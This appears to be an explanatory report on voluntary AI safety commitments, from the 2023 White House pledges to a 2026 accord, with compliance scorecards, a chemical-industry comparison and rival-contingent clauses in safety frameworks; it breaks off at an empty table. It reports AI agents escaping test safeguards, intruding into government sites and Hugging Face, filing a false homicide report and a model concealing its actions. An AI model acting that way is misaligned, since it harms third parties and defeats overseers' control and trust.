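# Can voluntary commitments by AI developers restrain those who do not comply?

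## What have AI developers promised, and who is left out?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish what they find and protect the models from theft. Some have also promised not to release a model if they cannot make it safe enough. These are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law requires a developer to make or keep. Governments in the United States, Britain and South Korea have brokered such commitments, as has a body close to the Chinese government. But a commitment restrains at most the company that makes it, and a dangerous model can also come from a company that promised nothing, from a government, or from someone who copied another developer's work. A non-compliant actor is a company, state or group that breaks a commitment or never made one.

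### Models, compute and tests

A general-purpose AI model is a very large file of numbers, which engineers call parameters or weights. In training, computers process huge quantities of text, images and other data, and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts the data well. Compute is the computing power needed to train a model and to run it afterwards. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out. The largest runs need so many specialised chips that few companies can afford them.

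A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the usual American examples. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) judged that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba were producing models at or very near the frontier by January 2025.

Nobody can yet tell everything a model can do by inspecting its weights, so developers have to test it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, run by its developer or by outsiders. Evaluators might ask the model for help with the hard steps of making a pathogen and have biologists grade the answers, or test whether it can break into a practice network. In red-teaming, a common form of evaluation, testers act as attackers and try to get the model to behave harmfully.

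After testing a model, many frontier developers release it by selling access while keeping the weights on their own servers. They can then watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run the open-weight model and alter it, for instance by training away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

### How a commitment differs from a contract, a law and a treaty

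If a company breaks a contract, the other party can sue. A law binds everyone within a state's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and the state can fine or prosecute those who break it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, is a law. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, contrasted the Act's binding duties on safety testing and incident reporting with the voluntary framework that President Donald Trump set up by executive order in June 2026. A treaty binds the states that join it. No world police force can enforce it, so the other members must respond to a breach themselves, for example by imposing sanctions or leaving the treaty. A treaty normally applies to companies only through the laws that its members pass at home.

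A company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces none of this from the commitment by itself. It may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of officials, and it may provoke the legislation it hoped to avoid. Whether those consequences are enough to make a company keep its commitment is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what exactly it promised.

### The White House commitments of 2023

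In July 2023 the administration of President Joe Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies undertook, in the text that the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), to:

1. red-team major new models, with outside experts as well as their own staff, for risks that include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves;
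2. share information with each other and with governments about dangerous abilities and about attempts to get round safeguards;
3. guard unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models;
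7. give priority to research on social risks, among them bias and threats to privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Read literally, this exempted every model already on the market and any new model that only matched GPT-4.

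Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to build a model more powerful than GPT-4, and the text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), used a different threshold, covering any model more powerful than the signatory's own best so far. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

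Ee and O'Brien pointed out at once, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the companies had not agreed on when a developer may publish a model's weights. Meta, which had published some of its most advanced models, differed from most of the others on this question. The companies also had not said how bad a red-teaming result would have to be to stop a release. A company could find that its model helped with weapons design, report this and release the model anyway, without clearly breaking any of the eight commitments.

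Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the commitments carried no penalties for companies that broke them, and that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor them. The Biden administration called the commitments a bridge to government action in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same ground. Biden's executive order on AI followed, and his successor's administration rescinded it, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

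### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next round of commitments tried to close the gap between testing and release. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. All seven of the original White House signatories joined, as did Cohere and IBM. The other seven companies had not signed the White House commitments: Elon Musk's company xAI, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025.

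Each signatory promised to publish its own safety framework, stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and it explains how it will keep the risk below them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company continues only if it judges that its safeguards bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. If no safeguard can do that, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

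That last clause is by far the strongest promise in any of these documents, but each company applies it to itself. The company sets the limit, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", measures how close its model has come to it, and decides whether its own safeguards suffice. It must explain how outsiders take part in checking its conduct "if at all", so it can keep the promise with no outside check. It may also revise its approach, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons. A signatory can therefore loosen its framework without breaking its word, and some frameworks let the company relax a safeguard if rivals go ahead without one.

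No penalty attaches to a breach. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* he added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a research non-profit that tests AI models.)

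The commitments also leave a gap because they define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. A developer a year behind the leaders is not covered, even if its new model can do everything that worried the leaders a year earlier.

### The Chinese commitments of 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit, although Singer says the organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand. Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed their own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Most of the major Chinese developers signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.ai, and the cloud arm of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

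The English text from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), the industry body that gathered the signatures, contains six commitments. The companies promise to set up safety teams, red-team models before release, secure their data, secure the software and hardware their systems run on, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and research the risks of newer systems such as AI agents. Much of this resembles the Seoul text closely enough that Singer thinks the drafters worked from it. The drafters also added a promise to take appropriate safety measures for open-source projects, which matters because Chinese developers publish many of their best models.

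The signatories agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they leave out the core of the Seoul commitments. They name no threshold at which development stops and do not promise to hold a model back. The text gives no reason for the omission. Singer suggests that Beijing wanted to be seen as embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology firms, and that red lines would have looked too restrictive.

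The text contains no penalty for a breach either, but it may carry more weight than a Western promise in the same words. The alliance takes its guidance from the ministry in charge of China's technology industry, and a think tank under that ministry announced the commitments. Singer also notes that recommendations and a self-discipline pledge produced by the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 became the groundwork for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that sign the new commitments therefore have some reason to expect them to become law.

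In July 2025 the sponsors restated the commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, report that DeepSeek was missing from that round. A commenter on the article disputes this, saying that the document was a work plan that no company had yet had the opportunity to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

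### The White House accord of 2026

American policy returned to voluntary promises in 2026. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government examines frontier models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In August the White House met the leading companies to settle how it would treat such models but did not publish the rules, so developers that have not seen them can hardly follow them. Smaller developers objected, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

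The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is public and one page long. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. He signed the accord with six company leaders: Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Three of the six companies had recently admitted to accidents in testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine noted.

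The signatories agreed to four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the passages at length:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that hack into systems on their own;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that someone fixes the faults;
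- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Auditors of banks and listed companies will recognise the design. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it concerns how a company supervises itself and sets no level of danger at which the company must stop. The National Law Review observes that the accord leaves the board committee free to decide what to do if an auditor finds something serious. The same article notes that the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard or testing method, and includes no duty to publish the results, no supervising agency and no penalty. The company picks and pays its own auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves, though the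 signatories accepted that it may one day make sense to turn the four layers into law.

A second meeting, on 3 December 2026, added dates. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement reported by the broadcaster CNA. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards they would audit against are due. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet and review compliance by 31 January, a softer wording than that of the other commitments. SpaceX attended the meeting, whereas the earlier signatory was xAI.

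### Who signed what

The promises are worded similarly, but their lists of signatories overlap less than one might expect. The table shows the date each selected developer signed.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul | China | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | July 2023 | May 2024 | – | September 2026 |
| Microsoft, Amazon | July 2023 | May 2024 | – | – |
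| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | – | September 2026 |
| xAI | – | May 2024 | – | September 2026 |
| Mistral AI | – | May 2024 | – | – |
| Zhipu.ai | – | May 2024 | December 2024 | – |
| MiniMax, 01.ai | – | February 2025 | December 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei | – | – | December 2024 | – |
| Moonshot AI | – | – | – | – |

Only the Seoul commitments have both American and Chinese signatories, and the largest Chinese developers did not sign them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have promised to test their models, but never to stop development if the risks are too great.

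### Four kinds of non-compliant actor

The most familiar case of non-compliance is a signatory that breaks its commitments. Such a signatory can be hard to identify because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a company can do half of what it promised, or do it in a way that outsiders cannot check. Restraining it takes somebody who can detect the breach and penalize it, such as an independent auditor backed by a regulator or a court.

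Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up backed by Alibaba, appears on none of the four lists of signatories, though the Chinese list names only the first companies to sign and others may have joined since. In January 2025 it had a reasoning model that Singer counted as a competitor to OpenAI's o1. Absence from a list is weak evidence of recklessness. The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House meeting in September 2026 and did not sign the accord. Yet Microsoft had signed both earlier texts and published a safety framework. A non-signatory has made no promise that others could hold it to, so restraining it takes a rule that applies without its consent, or control over something it needs, such as chips or access to a market.

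None of the four documents covers a state with its own AI programme. Trump signed the 2026 accord, but its four layers place duties only on the companies. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes a memorandum he had signed earlier, in June of that year, directing the American military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum shows the government pursuing AI for its own purposes while it asks companies to police themselves. Because it concerns adopting AI rather than training it, the memorandum is not evidence that the government has a secret frontier model. Restraining a state requires either an agreement with other states that lets each check what the others do, or a rival strong enough to compel it.

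The last kind of actor doesn't train a frontier model from scratch, but steals the weights, downloads them once a developer has published them, or copies a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Ee and O'Brien cite warnings from senior American officials, as early as 2023, that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The White House and Seoul signatories promised to guard their unreleased weights, but that promise doesn't cover weights they publish. Restraining this actor requires developers to act before the model gets out, by securing the weights, limiting what a stranger can extract through ordinary access, and not publishing a model whose misuse would be grave. Once copies are in circulation, the original developer's promises no longer govern their use, and the main thing left to control is the hardware that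 runs them.

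## Do the companies that sign keep their word?

The fullest check on any of these promises is Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 White House commitments. They looked for public evidence that the sixteen signatories had done what they promised, and found it for about half of the promised actions. The companies may have taken some of the other actions without making them public, and some of the evidence the researchers found amounts to very little.

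### How the 2025 study scored sixteen companies

The signatories never agreed on what would count as keeping the eight commitments, so Wang and colleagues had to decide. They split the text into 30 indicators, each quoted from the original, and wrote criteria for scoring every company yes or no. They divided red-teaming into three indicators: tests by the company's own staff, tests by outsiders, and tests that cover every listed danger. They also divided the protection of model weights into three: published security practices, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on which employees can access the weights.

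The researchers accepted only evidence that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024, such as research papers, model documentation, policies and blog posts. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. They read the main documents and ran a standard query through an AI search service for each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. Two of them then scored all 480 separately. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague, including promises to "advance" privacy and to protect children.

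The average score was 53.3% and the median 50%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

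The scores varied just as much from one promise to another:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on social risks | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| AI for society's great problems | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
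| Protection of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The last row has two values because Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the text and 100% in the charts. The lower figure fits their statement that no company got full marks, and the overall mean rounds to 53% either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators, while Meta and Nvidia were among those that met none. It is concerning that this area scored lowest, because a developer's promises don't bind people who steal its model weights.

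The low scores for securing model weights may understate how well companies protect them. Only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish anything, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to explain how. Some of the zeros belong to companies that mostly do not develop models and have few weights to protect.

Companies can also earn points under this method by doing nothing. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but only eight of the sixteen made audio or image models, and the others passed because they had nothing to mark. All sixteen got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Meta earned the child-protection point by partnering with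 child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues chose to credit such steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them.

The total is also a poor measure of danger. Seven of the 30 points are for public reporting and only three are for red-teaming. Three more are for work on problems such as climate change, for training students and workers, and for helping the public understand AI. The study cannot show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. Every company reported what its models can do, for example, but it would have wanted to tell its customers that anyway.

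### The 2026 scorecard

A newer assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), avoids some of these problems by relying on expert judgement. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey that the institute, an AI safety think tank, sent to the companies. They graded safety practice against an absolute standard, whether or not a company had promised anything.

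The Future of Life Institute gave no company better than a C+. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while Z.ai and Alibaba scored just under 0.9. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and this may have lowered their scores. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit its approach of publishing its models' weights.

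The index also helps to test the Seoul promise that is easiest to check, the publication of a safety framework. The institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had published none by June 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but neither had signed the Seoul commitments. METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had none. xAI published a framework, but the institute saw no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, which the Seoul commitments were meant to add.

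Some companies withdrew promises instead of breaking them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model nears a risk threshold, some of them citing their rivals. The same four companies once banned military uses of their models and have since reversed those bans. The Seoul text allows such revisions, so a study of breaches alone would miss much of this.

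### When a company means its promise and fails

OpenAI and Anthropic lead both scorecards, and both disclosed in 2026 that their agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, had intruded into other organisations' systems. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the first of these reports in July. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, OpenAI's agents repeatedly escaped the safeguards around their tests and hacked government websites and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) says that one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a homicide, and that the company's agents tried to fill in visa forms on the State Department's website.

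Some of the intrusions happened during cybersecurity tests, which both companies had promised to carry out. The companies did not promise in either the White House or the Seoul commitments that a model would never get out of a test, so the intrusions do not clearly breach either, but they do show that the safeguards did not work. Sanger (2026), a journalist who compared the 2026 accord with the 2023 commitments, notes that the companies discovered virtually all the cases after the fact. By their own accounts, he writes, the layers of early warning they had built since 2023 failed.

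People disagree about why. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, said that the logs showed the systems following their instructions. If he is right, the people who set up the tests are at fault, and the threat of a penalty might make them more careful. According to Sanger, executives were shocked to find that they do not entirely control the technology. If so, no penalty will be enough until somebody invents better controls. Each explanation could be true of some incidents.

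Reporting an incident, by contrast, requires no new science. Infobae relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI were in some cases slow to notify others, and unwillingness would explain those delays better than inability. A presidential task force co-chaired by Ferguson has since ordered all AI companies to report security incidents immediately.

A developer with weaker models, or one that doesn't examine its logs, will have fewer incidents to report, so the incidents do not prove that the lower-ranked companies are safer. OpenAI also halted work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when tests showed it covering up its actions, so some of its checks did work before release.

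### What could give a promise force

Reputational pressure is the easiest kind to apply, but it has not worked well so far. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement, even while the institute was publishing grades twice a year. The September 2026 accord gives critics little evidence to use, since a company may never share a damning audit with outsiders.

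Customers have more leverage, because they can take their money elsewhere. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presents the grades as something for businesses to consider when choosing a supplier. A bank buying access to a model could write into its contract a right to see the audit reports that the accord calls for, and could sue if the developer withheld them. But customers mostly ask about what affects them. All sixteen companies in the 2025 study published what their models can do, while only one published evidence of a programme against disloyal insiders.

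Employees can warn the public about things customers cannot see. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that a former Anthropic researcher has publicly warned that AI could become "smart enough to kill us". But employers can deter staff from speaking out. The Future of Life Institute judged Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. It found no clear channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Sanger writes that the accord's signatories agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm, but the four layers mention only an external auditor or evaluator.

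#### Can anyone breach the accord?

The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It has acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A developer that falsely tells the public that an independent auditor checks its models would risk a deception case.

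The wording of the accord may give the FTC little to use. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a veteran of the government committee that screens foreign investment compares the accord with the agreements that committee negotiates. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord's signatories state only that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. A company that doesn't implement them has not broken its word, and nobody can prove what it believed when it signed. The word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies agree to meet regularly and work on standards.

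Analysts at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reply that a public commitment lets agencies such as the FTC punish companies that break it. They see this as the accord's main strength, because it leaves companies flexibility while giving the government some power to enforce their promises. They describe the companies as promising that they "must" put the four layers in place, which is stronger than the accord's wording.

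The critic is right about the wording, but the companies are also due to make more definite statements. A signatory that announces it has met the December deadline for hiring an auditor is making a factual claim that may be false. The same is true of claims in safety frameworks and advertisements. However, a company can reduce its risk of a deception case by promising less. The FTC can also act against unfair practices whether or not a company has made a promise, so it could pursue a company that signed nothing, provided that the company does business in the United States.

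The Cato analysts themselves see gaps in the accord. It does not settle when a company's controls are "robust", and it is unclear whether a good audit would protect a company from a lawsuit. The analysts fear that this vagueness leaves the government free to punish companies it dislikes.

#### Where the FTC investigation stands

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026, before the accord existed. It confirmed this on 30 September, one day after the signing (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency uses such demands to find out whether particular conduct may be unfair or deceptive (The Legal 500, 2026, *FTC's Section 6(b) Orders On Personalized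 Pricing And Pay*). The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies claimed with what they did.

On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By 4 November it had not set a date for the testimony or filed a case against Anthropic or OpenAI, according to Infobae. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could bring substantial costs and force it to change the design of its models.

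Consumer law also fits these incidents poorly, because Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police were not customers misled about a product. The case eight states brought against OpenAI in October is more conventional, as it concerns harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to minors who use it.

#### From promise to law

A promise can also help bring about a law that binds every company. The Cato analysts see ideas similar to the accord's four layers in proposals before Congress. But the American record is discouraging. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that the Biden administration issued its executive order because it knew voluntary pledges would not be enough. Trump later revoked the order.

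If most of the industry adopts the four layers, a judge could treat them as the normal standard of care and hold a careless non-signatory to it, even without action by Congress. The Cato analysts raise this possibility and add that it would have to be litigated, which could take time.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation for long enough that researchers could measure the result. A 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned public opinion against chemical companies in general. In October 1989 the American industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered how a company should organise its work, and each company set its own pollution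 targets and assessed its own progress. The association did not require outside checks, and it expelled no member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with non-members, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

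They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry. The difference between that estimate and the actual emissions showed whether a facility was dirty or clean for its type. A company's score was the average of these differences over its facilities, and the yearly change in the score showed how fast the company was improving.

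Companies that polluted heavily for their type were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second finding is less certain, because the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period to estimate the effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it made its members improve faster.

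One explanation for why companies break their commitments is opportunism. Poor performers may join a voluntary programme to benefit from its reputation, and members can adopt its codes on paper but skip the expensive work. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) links such behaviour to how the whole industry often suffers when one company fails to regulate itself. AI developers are in a similar position, since one company's disaster could lead to regulation of them all.

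Non-members did improve faster after 1990 than before, and toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the decade. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the voluntary commitment put more pressure on non-members than on members, but King and Lenox's data cannot show whether this happened.

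King and Lenox contrasted Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, with the one that American nuclear power companies ran through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear industry had fewer companies, less competition and a regulator with real power. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need informed outsiders to impose penalties.

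The chemical industry later moved in that direction. By 2002 it had introduced a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox directly helped improve the programme.

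The 2026 accord improves on the original Responsible Care by providing for an external auditor from the beginning. But like the chemical codes, it doesn't require companies to achieve any particular result. Outsiders will also find it harder to check. King and Lenox could measure the conduct of Responsible Care members because federal law made factories report their emissions, whereas Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the AI companies chose to publish.

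## What happens to a promise when a rival does not make it?

A developer that delays a model to make it safer bears the losses from the delay, while a rival that promised nothing can use the time to catch up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore all put clauses in their safety frameworks that let them relax a safeguard if rivals do without it. The clauses differ on what a rival has to do before the promise changes.

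### How three developers write about their rivals

When OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The provision applies only if the competitor has released the system, so a rumour that it is training one is not enough. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the revision objected to the provision.

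In May 2026, OpenAI still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google DeepMind's wording is broader. The 2025 text of its Frontier Safety Framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and adds that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. A rival can trigger that condition by doing less than Google DeepMind recommends, even if it releases nothing dangerous.

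Anthropic has the most detailed wording. It rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 as version 3.0, with an appendix on competitors. The appendix in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, mostly concerns "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The company makes these commitments:

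- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
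- If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These commitments do not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case, although it says it would strongly consider it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that does not require it to pause. A single careless rival in such a race is therefore enough to make Anthropic's duty to delay optional.

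Some of the policy applies whatever rivals do. For example, Anthropic says it will keep up its protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models are risky too, it must explain its decision and publish a comparison with its competitors. If that reason plays a major role in the decision, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board. Otherwise the chief executive and one designated officer can approve the report.

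### Why Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did, though it had always kept the right to revise that promise. It says it changed the promise because of a collective action problem. The risk to society depends on what all developers do, so a careful company that stops while careless ones continue may leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

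GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason Anthropic had for changing its policy. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, it had to introduce very costly safeguards or even pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on Anthropic's old promises when they made important decisions. He thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking them, but he thinks the change makes it harder for developers and governments to trust each other in any future agreement. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can alter it at any time.

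He also questions why Anthropic should do less than it recommends for everyone. The gap is large in places. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers secure their weights against even well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Its own plan at that point is to complete ambitious security research projects. The collective action argument explains this gap poorly, because protecting your own weights is useful even if your rivals leave theirs exposed. It better explains reluctance to delay for long, because a rival can take the place of a developer that pauses.

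### A worked example with two developers

Suppose that two developers each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 50. If one races alone, it gets 100 and the pauser gets 0. If both race, each has an equal chance of winning the 100, so each expects 50. If either or both race, there is also a chance *p* of a catastrophe, in which case each developer gets −900 instead.

A developer whose rival pauses gets 50 by pausing too. If it races alone, its expected payoff is 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, or 100 − 1,000*p*. Racing alone is better only if *p* is below 5%.

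If the rival races, pausing is worth −900*p*, because the pauser also suffers the catastrophe. Racing is worth 50(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, which is higher at any *p* below 100%. The example assumes that two racers are no more likely to cause a catastrophe than one, so the second developer adds no danger by racing.

| Chance of catastrophe | Own choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
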